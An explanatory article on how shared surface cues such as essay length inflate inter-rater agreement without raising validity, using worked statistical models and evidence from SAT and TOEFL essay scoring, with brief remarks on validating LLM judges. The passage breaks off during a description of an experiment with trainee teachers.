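# How shared surface cues produce high agreement between raters

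## What rater agreement measures

Inter-rater agreement is how closely the scores of two or more raters match when they score the same work. A rater may be an examiner who marks essays, a research assistant who labels classroom transcripts, or a large language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. Examination boards and researchers commonly report high agreement as a sign that readers can trust the scores. But raters can also agree because they all respond to the same surface cue, a feature that anyone can notice without judging the content, such as a text's length, rare words or fluent style.

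Two markers each grade the same 100 essays as pass or fail. They both pass 40, both fail another 40, and disagree on the remaining 20, with each marker passing ten that the other fails.

| | Marker B passes | Marker B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker A passes** | 40 | 10 |
| **Marker A fails** | 10 | 40 |

Observed agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Some of this would arise even if the markers tossed coins. Each of them passes half the essays, so by luck alone both would pass a given essay with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would fail it with the same probability. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, expresses the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible above chance:

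κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) repeats the bands that Landis and Koch suggested in 1977, under which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything higher is "substantial". The two markers' kappa is on the border between these bands, and many research teams would accept their work.

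Now suppose that neither marker read the essays. Each glanced at the pages, guessed the word count and passed whatever looked longer than 500 words. They would agree on the essays that were clearly longer or shorter than that, and sometimes disagree on those close to 500 words. Two such markers could produce exactly the table above, with the same kappa of 0.60, because the formula uses only their verdicts and not the content of the essays. The correction for chance doesn't prevent this, since it removes only the agreement expected from how often each marker passes an essay. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news articles labelled for cues that trigger cognitive biases, describes this baseline as two annotators who mark articles at random, each at their own rate. Agreement that arises because both markers respond to the same feature therefore still raises kappa, whether that feature is the quality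 of the argument or the length of the essay.

### Quality, reliability and validity

In scoring, quality is whatever the scores are supposed to measure, which testing specialists call the "construct". An examination board might define it as strength of argument and command of written English, while a company testing a chatbot might define it as correctness and usefulness.

Reliability is how far scores would repeat with another rater or on another occasion. Agreement between raters is a partial estimate of it. Two markers may agree perfectly about a student's essay on school uniforms even though the same student would have written far worse on taxation. Their agreement doesn't measure how much the student's writing varies between topics.

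The standard model of reliability, classical test theory, splits every observed score into a true score and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. The name "true score" is a little misleading, because it means the average score a piece of work would receive over endlessly many repeated scorings, whatever influenced those scorings. If two raters mark essays by counting words, the essays still have true scores, but those scores are estimates of length.

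Validity is how far scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the field's main reference work, is published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It ties validity to a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, rather than to the test in general. Scores from raters who count words are decent evidence of which essays are long, and they mislead only when someone treats them as evidence of which essays are good.

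Construct-irrelevant variance is the variation in scores caused by something the test is not meant to measure. *Chapter 7 Definitions* (Brookhart and Chappuis, 2021) gives its informal name as "test score pollution". An example in the *Standards* is handwriting, which should not affect a judge who is marking the content of an essay. If every judge gives higher marks for neat handwriting, the error is systematic, which lowers validity but leaves reliability unchanged. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for LLM judges, the large language models that developers prompt to score or compare answers. It treats inconsistent results on repetition as a problem of reliability and bias as a problem of validity.

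Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on how the board has defined quality. A wide vocabulary, for example, is relevant in a language examination but not in a physics answer. Whether length is irrelevant is disputed, since an essay may be longer because its writer had more to say.

### What the other statistics report

Kappa in its plain form suits categories. For graded scores, researchers choose among several other statistics, and Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) point out in *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* that these take different values on the same data. An artificial case shows how much they can differ. Marker A gives five essays the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. Marker B ranks the essays identically but scores each one point lower, giving them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

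| Statistic | Value for the five essays |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (for interval scores) | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line. It is unaffected by a constant difference in severity, so it can reach 1.00 even if two markers never give the same score. Stemler distinguishes consistency estimates like this one from consensus estimates, such as exact agreement and kappa, which require the scores themselves to match. Tinsley and Weiss (1975) had already set out to clarify this distinction for counselling psychologists in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement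 of Subjective Judgments*.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is a version of kappa for ordered scores. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a three-point gap as 9, and then compares the average squared gap with the average expected by chance. For the five essays, the average squared gap is 1. It would be 5 if each marker's scores were randomly reassigned among the essays, so QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, regardless of size, and is below zero for these essays.

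Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it accepts any number of raters, several types of scale and missing scores. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) reports alphas above 0.8 for six of eight indicators, but 0.72 for "reasoning" and 0.68 for "perspective", which by convention support only tentative conclusions. The paper also shows why agreement scores can be hard to compare across studies. An earlier project computed its kappas after dropping every sentence on which most annotators failed to agree, which excluded the hard cases.

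The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation between pieces of work by the total variation, including the part due to raters. Researchers can compute it so that differences in raters' severity count as error (absolute agreement, 0.83 in the table) or are ignored (consistency, 1.00). If a report gives only "the ICC", readers can't tell which version it used.

Agreement "within one point" is the share of items on which two scores differ by one point or less. It is the easiest of these figures to score well on because the scale is short. On a scale from 1 to 4, two raters who pick scores at random, each score equally often, will land within a point of each other 62.5% of the time. Real raters avoid the extremes, which raises the figure further. If each rater gives 40% of essays a 2, 40% a 3, 10% a 1 and 10% a 4, random scoring yields 82%. If they use only 2 and 3, it yields 100%. Stemler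 remarks that a figure below 90% would be surprising on so short a scale.

A high rate of agreement within one point hardly ever means that raters were careful. Skewed data can cause the opposite problem by lowering a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa, so a low kappa does not always mean that raters were careless. In *BAIT*, two annotators looked for the bandwagon effect in 50 articles. One marked it in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 articles, a raw rate of 0.90, but two people who answered "no" that often would agree 87% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.23. Because skew can have this effect, *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own output, also reports the raw rate at which all three of its human annotators agreed, which was 81%.

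Every value in the table comes only from two columns of scores. A better statistic can account for chance agreement, differences in rater severity or the size of disagreements, but it cannot show why the scores match.

### Why agreement became the usual evidence

Researchers rely on agreement mainly because they can rarely observe quality directly. A thermometer maker can check an instrument against the freezing point of water, but researchers have no such reference point for the merit of an essay. They can compare essay marks with outside criteria, such as students' later university grades, but these take years to become available, depend on much besides writing, and correlate only modestly with the marks. Measuring agreement only requires a second rater to mark the same essays.

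The first complaint examiners had to answer was also about disagreement. Equally knowledgeable readers had given widely different marks to the same essays. Examination boards responded by pooling several readers' marks, training readers on a common scoring guide, and sending an essay to a third reader when the first two differed by more than a point. Agreement was the natural measure of whether these remedies worked. Agreement also saves money. Stemler notes that once two judges have shown that they apply a scoring guide alike, they can split the remaining work, though he advises an overlap of about 30% to catch any drift in their scoring.

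Checks reported under other names, such as accuracy, often measure agreement too. The annotators of *Play Favorites* had to match a "gold" set of 210 items, and their accuracy averaged 91%. The gold labels came from a second team with more expertise and training, so this figure measures agreement with better-prepared raters. The check is a sensible precaution, but it still relies on human rating. *BAIT* goes further and treats the agreement between its two annotators as the practical ceiling for evaluating models.

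*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers studying AI in education often use a single coefficient, such as kappa, to decide whether labels count as "ground truth". It cites a review of work on AI in higher education in which 51.5% of the articles gave no reliability figures or coding protocols, and adds that researchers who do report something often give only an agreement score.

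### From "they agree" to "they are right"

Boards are right to treat low agreement as a warning, because raters who disagree as often as coin-tossers would cannot all be measuring quality well. In the opening example, two markers disagreed on 20 of 100 essays. If each essay deserves either a pass or a fail, one marker must be wrong on every disputed essay. At least 20 of their 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. If they had disagreed on 50 essays, about as many as if they had tossed coins, the limit would be 75%.

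The assumption sometimes fails. Thomas and colleagues describe a tutor's hint that one expert labels "effective scaffolding" and another, just as defensibly, "giving away the answer". Disagreement may also be systematic. One of *BAIT*'s annotators found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. *BAIT* attributes the gap to different thresholds rather than inconsistent judgement.

On each of the 80 undisputed essays, the markers are either both right or both wrong, and the table doesn't show which. Their average accuracy across all the essays could therefore be anywhere between 10% and 90%. Disagreement limits how accurate raters can be on average, but high agreement doesn't guarantee a useful minimum. To conclude that raters are right because they agree, one has to assume that only quality could have led them to the same scores. That assumption is false for the word-counters, and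 for any other group with a habit in common. Thomas and colleagues imagine annotators who record "student engagement" by counting raised hands. These annotators would agree almost perfectly but miss every student who is quietly absorbed.

There is reason to expect this to happen often, because raters agree most easily on what is easiest to see. Thomas and colleagues contrast low-inference tasks, such as counting the words a student spoke, with high-inference ones, such as recognising confusion or productive struggle. Kappa tends to be high on low-inference tasks and is much harder to raise on high-inference ones, although high-inference ratings are often more strongly associated with what students go on to learn. A team under pressure to reach a kappa of 0.8 therefore has an incentive to move its definitions towards things people can count.

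Training can have a similar effect. Stemler cites a warning from the measurement specialist John Linacre that training judges to a forced consensus may make their ratings less independent and threaten the validity of the scores. Thomas and colleagues object to researchers who discuss disagreements until kappa crosses a threshold, because the resulting agreement may reflect rules of thumb that the annotators have come to share. Some training is necessary, because untrained raters may each be scoring something different. But the agreement that follows partly results from the training, so it is weaker evidence than the same agreement between people who had never met.

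The problem can also pass from human raters to LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that early work defended LLM judges chiefly by showing that their scores correlate with human scores, which is called convergent validity. This works only if the human scores are valid. They doubt that this is always so, because projects in the field have defined their criteria inconsistently and given annotators vague instructions. If the human raters rewarded length, a model that rewards length will match them well, and its developers will report the match as a success.

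## How a shared cue raises agreement without raising validity

Markers who only count words are an extreme case. Most raters who respond to length also respond to quality, and every rater has moods, tastes and lapses of attention. A simple model of a single score has room for all three influences:

score = q × quality + l × length + private noise

The weights q and l measure how strongly a rater responds to an essay's quality and length. Private noise is whatever moves one rater's score without moving the other's, such as tiredness or a personal dislike of semicolons. It is unrelated to quality, length and the other rater's noise. All the variables are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. If l is 0.8, an essay one standard deviation longer than average scores 0.8 standard deviations higher than an average-length essay of the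 same quality. The weights and correlations in the worked cases are invented for illustration.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a more general model of this kind for expert judges. Each judge's opinion is a weighted sum of any number of cues plus random error, and the correlation between two judges follows from the weights, the errors and the correlations among the cues. The essay model has only two components besides noise and assumes that raters can perceive quality to some degree.

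The correlation between two standardised variables is the average of their products. To find the agreement between two raters with the same weights, one therefore multiplies their scores and takes the average. Private noise drops out, because it is unrelated to everything it multiplies. What remains is quality times quality, length times length, and two products of quality with length. If ρ is the correlation between quality and length across the essays, then:

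agreement = q² + l² + 2qlρ

validity = q + lρ

correlation with length = l + qρ

Agreement here is the Pearson correlation between the two raters' scores, and validity is the correlation between a rater's scores and quality. The length weight adds l² to agreement whether or not length is related to quality, but it affects validity only through ρ.

Partial agreement is the correlation left between the two raters once length is held fixed:

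partial agreement = (agreement − (correlation with length)²) / (1 − (correlation with length)²)

The numerator removes the agreement that length accounts for, and the denominator rescales the remainder to the variation in scores that length doesn't explain. A later section covers the complications of using this formula on real marks.

### When length is unrelated to quality

Suppose long essays are on average no better or worse than short ones, so ρ is 0. Two length-led raters give quality a weight of 0.3 and length a weight of 0.8. Two quality-led raters give quality a weight of 0.7 and ignore length.

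| | Length-led raters | Quality-led raters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality (q) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weight on length (l) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Share of score variance that is noise | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Agreement | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Validity | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Partial agreement, length held fixed | 0.25 | 0.49 |

If an examination board hired whichever pair of raters agreed more, it would choose the length-led pair, whose scores follow quality less than half as closely as the quality-led pair's. The quality-led raters agree less because about half the variation in their scores is noise, which is plausible because quality is harder to see than length.

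If the length-led raters scored essays of equal length, their scores would vary only with quality and noise. Their agreement would be 0.25, the partial agreement in the table, and their validity would be 0.50. Restoring the differences in length raises agreement from 0.25 to 0.73 and lowers validity from 0.50 to 0.30. The variation that length adds to the scores is noise with respect to quality, but both raters share it, so it counts as agreement.

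A length-led rater and a quality-led rater would agree at only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In a team of mostly length-led raters, the quality-led rater would therefore look careless, and a supervisor who retrained or dismissed outliers would lose the team's best judge.

Broomell and Budescu recount that Einhorn in 1974 listed agreement with other experts among the necessary conditions of expertise. Weiss and Shanteau replied in 2003 that such agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient. They proposed identifying experts by how sharply and consistently they discriminate between different cases. The quality-led outlier illustrates their point. But their test has the same weakness as agreement, because a length-led rater discriminates sharply and consistently between long and short essays.

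### What happens when a board adds more raters

How much a board gains by pooling marks depends on how closely its raters agree. Hogarth published a formula in 1978, which Broomell and Budescu restate, for the validity of the average of J raters:

pooled validity = √J × validity / √(1 + (J − 1) × agreement)

| Number of raters averaged | Validity, length-led | Validity, quality-led |
|---|---|---|
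| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| No limit | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Averaging cancels private noise, because one rater's lapse is unlikely to coincide with another's, but it doesn't remove the effect of length, which is the same for every length-led rater. As a panel of length-led raters grows, its average approaches 0.3 × quality + 0.8 × length, which correlates with quality at 0.3/√0.73, or about 0.35. The average of the quality-led raters approaches quality itself.

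The length-led panel would look excellent if judged only by agreement. If a board set up two panels of ten length-led raters, the panels' average marks would correlate at 0.96, but each average would have a validity of only 0.34.

A noisier rater can improve a panel of length-led raters more than another length-led rater can. For example, if a marker gives quality a weight of 0.3 and length no weight, 91% of the variation in the marker's scores is noise. This marker is no more valid than a length-led rater, and their scores correlate at only 0.09. Yet the average of their scores has a validity of 0.41, which no number of length-led raters could reach. Hogarth concluded more generally that an additional expert is more valuable if he or she lowers the average correlation within the group, whereas a board that recruits for high agreement favours experts who raise it.

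The raters' remaining disagreements would not reveal the problem either. Rasch models, which estimate a single underlying measure from many ratings, require local independence. *Investigating Judge Local Independence* explains that this condition holds when the measure accounts for all the systematic differences in the data and leaves only unrelated residuals. If the raters all relied partly on length, the estimated measure would be a mixture of quality and length. The residuals would contain only each rater's own noise, so they would look as independent as the model requires.

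### The lens model equation

Psychologists who study judgement have had a formula for separating sources of agreement since the 1960s. It comes from the lens model, which describes how people use visible cues to infer something they can't observe directly. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fritz Heider, whose colleague Egon Brunswik developed it to study visual perception. Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgement in 1955. In his example, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

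In this model, a cue's ecological validity is how strongly it relates to the thing being judged, cue utilisation is how strongly the cue relates to the person's judgements, and achievement is how well those judgements match the truth. In the essay model, the ecological validity of length is ρ, its utilisation is the correlation between scores and length, and achievement is the validity of the scores.

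Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, credit Hammond's group and Ledyard Tucker with the equation that breaks achievement into parts. The same equation describes agreement if a second judge takes the place of the truth, as Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, point out. In full, it is:

r12 = G·R1·R2 + C·√(1−R1²)·√(1−R2²)

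To use it, an analyst lists some measurable cues and fits a linear regression for each rater, predicting that rater's scores from the cues. The terms are then:

- r12 is the agreement between the two raters.
- R1 and R2 are the correlations between each rater's actual scores and the scores predicted from the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and it is high when the raters use the cues in similar ways.
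- C is the correlation between the residuals, the parts of the two raters' scores that the cues don't predict.

Suppose the analyst of the length-led pair has measured only word count. Each rater's scores correlate with length at 0.8, so R1 and R2 are both 0.8. Both sets of predictions rise in a straight line with length, so G is 1. The first term of the equation is therefore 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the second term, C is 0.25 and √(1 − 0.64) is 0.6 for each rater, which gives 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The two terms add up to 0.73, of which 0.64 comes from length.

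With a single cue on the list, C is simply partial agreement. Rearranging the equation also gives a version of the partial agreement formula for raters who respond to length unequally. If a1 and a2 are the two raters' correlations with length, then:

partial agreement = (r12 − a1·a2) / (√(1−a1²)·√(1−a2²))

Researchers who use the lens model often leave out the C term. Doherty and colleagues omit it because it is usually small. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, also excluded it from their analysis of 31 studies, citing an average C of 0.08 in earlier research. That average comes from studies that compared judges with a known outcome, usually using several cues. When word count is the only cue included, any shared response to quality ends up in C, so an analyst who dropped the term would discard the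 most important part of the agreement.

C can be positive even when raters don't recognise quality. If both raters ignored quality and gave neat handwriting the same weight of 0.3, C would again be 0.25. Scholten and colleagues add that C can differ from zero because people combine cues in ways that a linear regression doesn't capture.

Doherty and colleagues treat R as a measure of consistency and suggest 1 − R² as an estimate of "occasion noise", the variation in a judge's responses to the same case. That is reasonable if the list of cues includes everything the judge responds to. If word count is the only cue listed, the estimate for a quality-led rater would be 1.00, wrongly implying that the scores are entirely random, when nearly half their variation reflects quality.

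### When longer essays are better

A shared cue can carry real information, which gives raters good reason to rely on it. In a study from the 1980s, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year. They all received the same five facts, including how many pages advertisers had already committed to buy. Broomell and Budescu give the average correlation between the forecasters as 0.60, and Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann list the correlation between forecasts and actual sales as 0.75.

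Length may also be a useful cue. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, and two raters each give quality a weight of 0.3 and length a weight of 0.6. Their agreement is 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.63. Their validity is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60, and half of it comes through length. If they stopped responding to length but were otherwise just as noisy, their validity would fall to 0.44, so relying on length makes them better raters of these essays.

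Partial agreement for this pair is only 0.15, which makes the raters look worse than they are. Holding length fixed also removes whatever part of quality correlates with length, so low partial agreement alone doesn't show that raters are ignoring quality.

Now suppose the same two raters, with the same weights and noise, mark a new set of essays in which quality and length are unrelated. The variance of their scores falls from 1 to 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.37 = 0.82, where 0.37 is the noise. Agreement becomes 0.45/0.82 = 0.55, and validity becomes 0.3/√0.82 = 0.33. The table adds a third set of essays, in which weaker writers tend to write more.

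| Correlation between quality and length | Agreement | Validity | Validity if the raters ignored length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| −0.5 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

When the correlation disappears, agreement drops by about an eighth and validity by almost half. A board that monitored only agreement might attribute the change to slightly weaker marking that year. At this point, the raters' scores would be more valid if they ignored length. In the last row, their scores are unrelated to quality, but their agreement is still 0.42.

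Agreement falls only because quality and length are no longer correlated. Correlated cues can produce agreement even between raters who respond to different things. If one rater responded only to quality and another only to length, each with a weight of 0.8, their agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 on the original essays and zero on the second set. Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation among cues usually affects agreement more than the similarity of the judges' weights does. They tested their model with 16 fantasy-baseball players, who estimated the value of professional players from four or five statistics. The participants' agreement was 0.88 when the average correlation among the statistics was 0.74, and 0.61 when it was 0.27. Essay raters with quite different habits could likewise agree if the cues they relied on tended to occur in the same essays.

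Length can be a good cue to quality in ordinary samples because the same causes produce both. A student who knows the subject and writes easily tends to write more and better. But adding words to an essay doesn't give its writer more knowledge. Once students learn that long essays earn high marks, or developers train a language model on ratings that favour long answers, length begins to vary for reasons unrelated to quality. Raters may still give length the same weight, even though it now correlates less with quality.

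Padding can even raise agreement. Suppose the writers of the original essays add padding in different amounts, unrelated to the quality of the essay or its original length, and that these amounts vary as much as the original lengths did. The correlation between quality and length falls from 0.50 to 0.35. If the raters still give the same credit for each extra page, their scores spread out more, and much of the added spread is common to both of them. Their agreement rises from 0.63 to 0.73 while their validity falls from 0.60 to 0.51. (If every writer added the same number of words, none of these correlations would change.)

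Raters might notice that a cue has stopped working and give it less weight. Scholten and colleagues study how people learn this in experiments where they find out after each judgement whether they were right. Until people have learned which cues are valid, they tend to rely on the most noticeable ones, such as the length of an essay. Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether their judgements were right. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann excluded experiments with continuous feedback from their analysis for this reason, noting for instance that physicians often never learn how a patient fared. Essay markers often lack this feedback too. They may hear how closely they agree with other markers, but this gives them little reason to stop relying on length.

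### Why reliability sets a ceiling but no floor

In psychological and educational measurement, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. This limit follows from the pooling formula if agreement is used to estimate reliability. As the number of raters grows without limit, pooled validity approaches a single rater's validity divided by √agreement. No correlation can exceed 1, so a single rater's validity cannot exceed √agreement.

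The quality-led raters reach their validity ceiling of √0.49 = 0.70, while the length-led raters have a validity of 0.30, well below their ceiling of √0.73 = 0.85. The ceiling exists because private noise is unrelated to quality, so the more of it a score contains, the less closely the score can follow quality. Higher agreement means less private noise and therefore a higher ceiling, but the remaining variation in scores can come from a shared cue instead of quality.

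The rule doesn't set a similar minimum for validity. Two raters with no weight on quality and a weight of about 0.85 on length would agree at 0.73 and have a validity of zero. Two raters who preferred weak arguments, with a weight of −0.3 on quality and 0.8 on length, would have a validity of −0.30 but also agree at 0.73, because squaring the weight removes the minus sign. Agreement of 0.73 is therefore compatible with any validity from about −0.85 to 0.85.

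High validity does guarantee some agreement. Broomell and Budescu's formulas imply that two raters who each have validity V must agree at 2V² − 1 or more. If their validity is 0.9, their agreement is at least 0.62. At a validity of 0.7, the minimum is slightly below zero, so positive agreement is no longer guaranteed. Broomell and Budescu used this minimum to ask whether experts might agree simply because they are all accurate. Across the range of settings they plotted, agreement in their model was at least halfway between the minimum and perfect agreement, and they concluded that accuracy alone was a weak explanation. If quality is held fixed instead of length, the length-led raters would still agree at 0.70 and the quality-led raters would not agree at all, but this calculation requires a measure of quality.

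The ceiling also assumes that the raters are interchangeable, so low agreement in a mixed team doesn't limit the validity of its best rater. The length-led and quality-led raters agree at 0.21, which would put the ceiling at 0.46, the square root of 0.21, but the quality-led rater's validity is 0.70.

Psychologists who study employee ratings have disputed whether agreement should stand in for reliability. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argued that differences between raters are partly systematic rather than random error, so the correlation between raters can be higher or lower than the true reliability. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, defended the usual practice. On their view, the reliability of the raters led by length could well be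 0.73, and their only fault would be in validity. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that a measurement model should be closely tied to an explanation of how the scores arise.

The essay model is a small example of such an account, but agreement alone doesn't determine its weights. Agreement is one number, and the model has three unknowns: q, l and ρ. Counting the words gives a second number, the correlation between scores and length, which still isn't enough. In the example with useful length, the raters had an agreement of 0.63 and their scores correlated with length at 0.75. Those two figures are consistent with a validity of 0.60 if quality and length correlate at 0.5, and with a validity of 0.26 if they are unrelated.

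## Essay length and the scores of trained human raters

Trained raters' essay scores usually correlate highly with length, and they follow length even when the scoring guide doesn't mention it. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) is a review of the evidence, written for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL test of English as a foreign language. Most of the studies Powers selected found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, according to *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line prediction from length accounts for, so word count alone accounted for between 25% and 49% in these studies.

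### The SAT essay

In March 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, its college admission test in the United States. Two trained raters each scored each essay from 1 to 6, and the student received the sum.

Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected within weeks. He had received sample essays at a conference, and he told Connecticut Public (2005) that he realised he could score the ungraded ones before reading them. He entered the word counts and scores in a spreadsheet and found the highest correlation he had ever seen in test data. The shortest samples, typically about 100 words, scored 1, and the longest, about 400 words, scored 6. The Columbia Journalism Review repeated his best-known claim, that anyone who graded the essays by length without reading them would "be right over 90 percent of the time". Perelman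 wrote in *New SAT*, a Los Angeles Times article, that the test "encourages wordiness". He also complained that the official guide allowed raters to overlook factual errors, such as dating the start of the American Revolution to 1842.

Kobrin, Deng and Shaw (2007), three College Board researchers, tested Perelman's claim about length on a much larger sample in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* Temporary staff counted the words in 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. Word count correlated with score at 0.62 and explained 39% of the variance. The correlation varied little between essay topics (0.57 to 0.68) or groups of students (0.59 to 0.65). An extra hundred words was associated with about 1.3 more points on the scale from 2 to 12. Predictions from word count were still typically wrong by about 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for guessing the average score every time. The researchers concluded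 that the correlation was much lower than Perelman had claimed.

Both results could be accurate. Examiners publish sample essays to illustrate every score, so very high and very low scores are more common among samples than among essays from an ordinary sitting. If Perelman's samples covered the six scores evenly, their scores would be about twice as spread out as those in the College Board's study. If average length also rose with score at the same rate as in that study, the wider spread alone would raise a correlation of 0.62 to about 0.85. Samples are probably also clearer examples of their scores than most essays are, which would raise the correlation further.

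Kobrin and colleagues also found some evidence that raters responded to how long an essay looked. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points, compared with 5.3 for those that didn't. Most of this gap reflected word count, but 0.7 points remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Essays with the same word count can differ in whether they reach the second page only because of handwriting, spacing or layout, which have little to do with how well someone writes. However, the adjustment assumes that scores rise with word count in a straight line, so some of the remaining gap might come from very short essays that scored lower than that line predicts.

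Kobrin and colleagues defended the test by arguing that writers need a certain length to develop a point of view, and that raters were supposed to reward development. They pointed to a 220-word essay, well below the average of 290, that received 11 points out of 12. This shows that a short essay could score well, but it is weak evidence of the general pattern, since a correlation of 0.62 leaves room for many exceptions.

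### Length and the scores for separate skills

Raters' scores can follow essay length closely. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, analysed 465 essays on each of two TOEFL topics. Each essay had an overall score and separate scores for development, organisation, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). The overall score correlated with word count at 0.89 on one topic and 0.90 on the other. The essays varied widely in length, which helps to explain the high correlations. For example, among essays with unusual combinations of scores on the first topic, one group averaged 98 words and another 371.

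By the usual standards these were good scores. The reliability of the six scores, based on two ratings each, ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and each score's correlation with the overall score was between 0.72 and 0.90. When Lee and colleagues held length fixed, the correlations with the overall score fell to between 0.24 and 0.55. The correlation for development fell from 0.88 to 0.35 on both topics. The original high figures may therefore not mean that an essay's strengths tend to come together and that the raters recognised them consistently.

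With essay length held fixed, the three language scores (vocabulary, sentence variety and grammar) still had correlations of 0.44 to 0.55 with the overall score, while development and organisation had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35. This could be because raters judged development largely by how much a student had written. It could also be because developing an argument takes more words, so that holding length fixed removes real differences in development.

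### Longer essays by equally proficient students

One way to separate these explanations is to compare students who know English equally well but write essays of different lengths. Fleckenstein and colleagues did this with 2,389 essays by eleventh-grade students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write about whether a teacher's ability to relate well to students is more important than excellent knowledge of the subject. Two experienced ETS raters scored each essay from 0 to 5, and their agreement (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.67. The essays averaged 311 words, with a standard deviation of 82.

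The researchers estimated each pupil's proficiency from an English grade, a reading test, a listening test and the pupil's opinion of his or her own writing in English. Proficiency correlated with essay length at only 0.36. They then tested how well proficiency and length predicted the raters' scores. In every prediction, they also accounted for country, gender, general cognitive ability and whether the pupil wrote at the start or end of the school year.

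| Main predictors | Share of variance in scores explained |
|---|---|
| Proficiency | 38% |
| Length | 40% |
| Proficiency and length | 62% |

Essay length predicted the scores about as well as proficiency did, and adding length to proficiency raised the explained share of the variation in scores by 24 percentage points. Among pupils of equal measured proficiency, an essay 82 words longer scored about 0.3 points higher.

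Fleckenstein and colleagues thought this could point to bias, but they acknowledged that their measure of proficiency was incomplete. It did not test grammar or vocabulary, or assess how well the pupils wrote in their first language. A pupil may read English well but struggle to build an argument. Even a perfect measure of a pupil's overall proficiency would not show whether the pupil was having a good or bad day when writing the essay. If pupils wrote more on their good days, length would predict the scores of fair raters too.

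These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the raters' agreement is connected with length. If the final scores, which usually averaged the two raters' scores, correlated with length at about 0.6, each rater's own scores would correlate with it at about 0.55, because a single score contains more noise than an average. If kappa is treated as an ordinary correlation, 0.55², or about 0.30, of the agreement of 0.67 is connected with length, and the agreement with length held constant is about 0.53. The raters therefore agreed on a good deal besides length, and part of the 0.30 may reflect higher scores that the longer essays deserved.

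Length raises agreement by making essays easier to tell apart, but a long essay isn't necessarily easier to score. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes work by Wolfe and colleagues, who found in 2016 that raters scored shorter essays more accurately. Raters may easily agree that a 400-word essay deserves a higher score than a 100-word one, but find it harder to agree on the longer essay's exact score.

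### Trainee teachers and the same essays

Fleckenstein and colleagues followed this analysis with an experiment in which length and expert score were unrelated. They took essays from the first study that the ETS raters had scored 2, 3 or 4 and divided them into short (up to 261 words), medium and long (319 words or more). They chose five essays for each of the nine combinations of score and length. Some combinations were rare among the 1,308 eligible essays. Only 22 essays with a score of 4 were short, compared with 218 that were long, and only 15 essays with a score of 2 were long, compared with 147 that were short.

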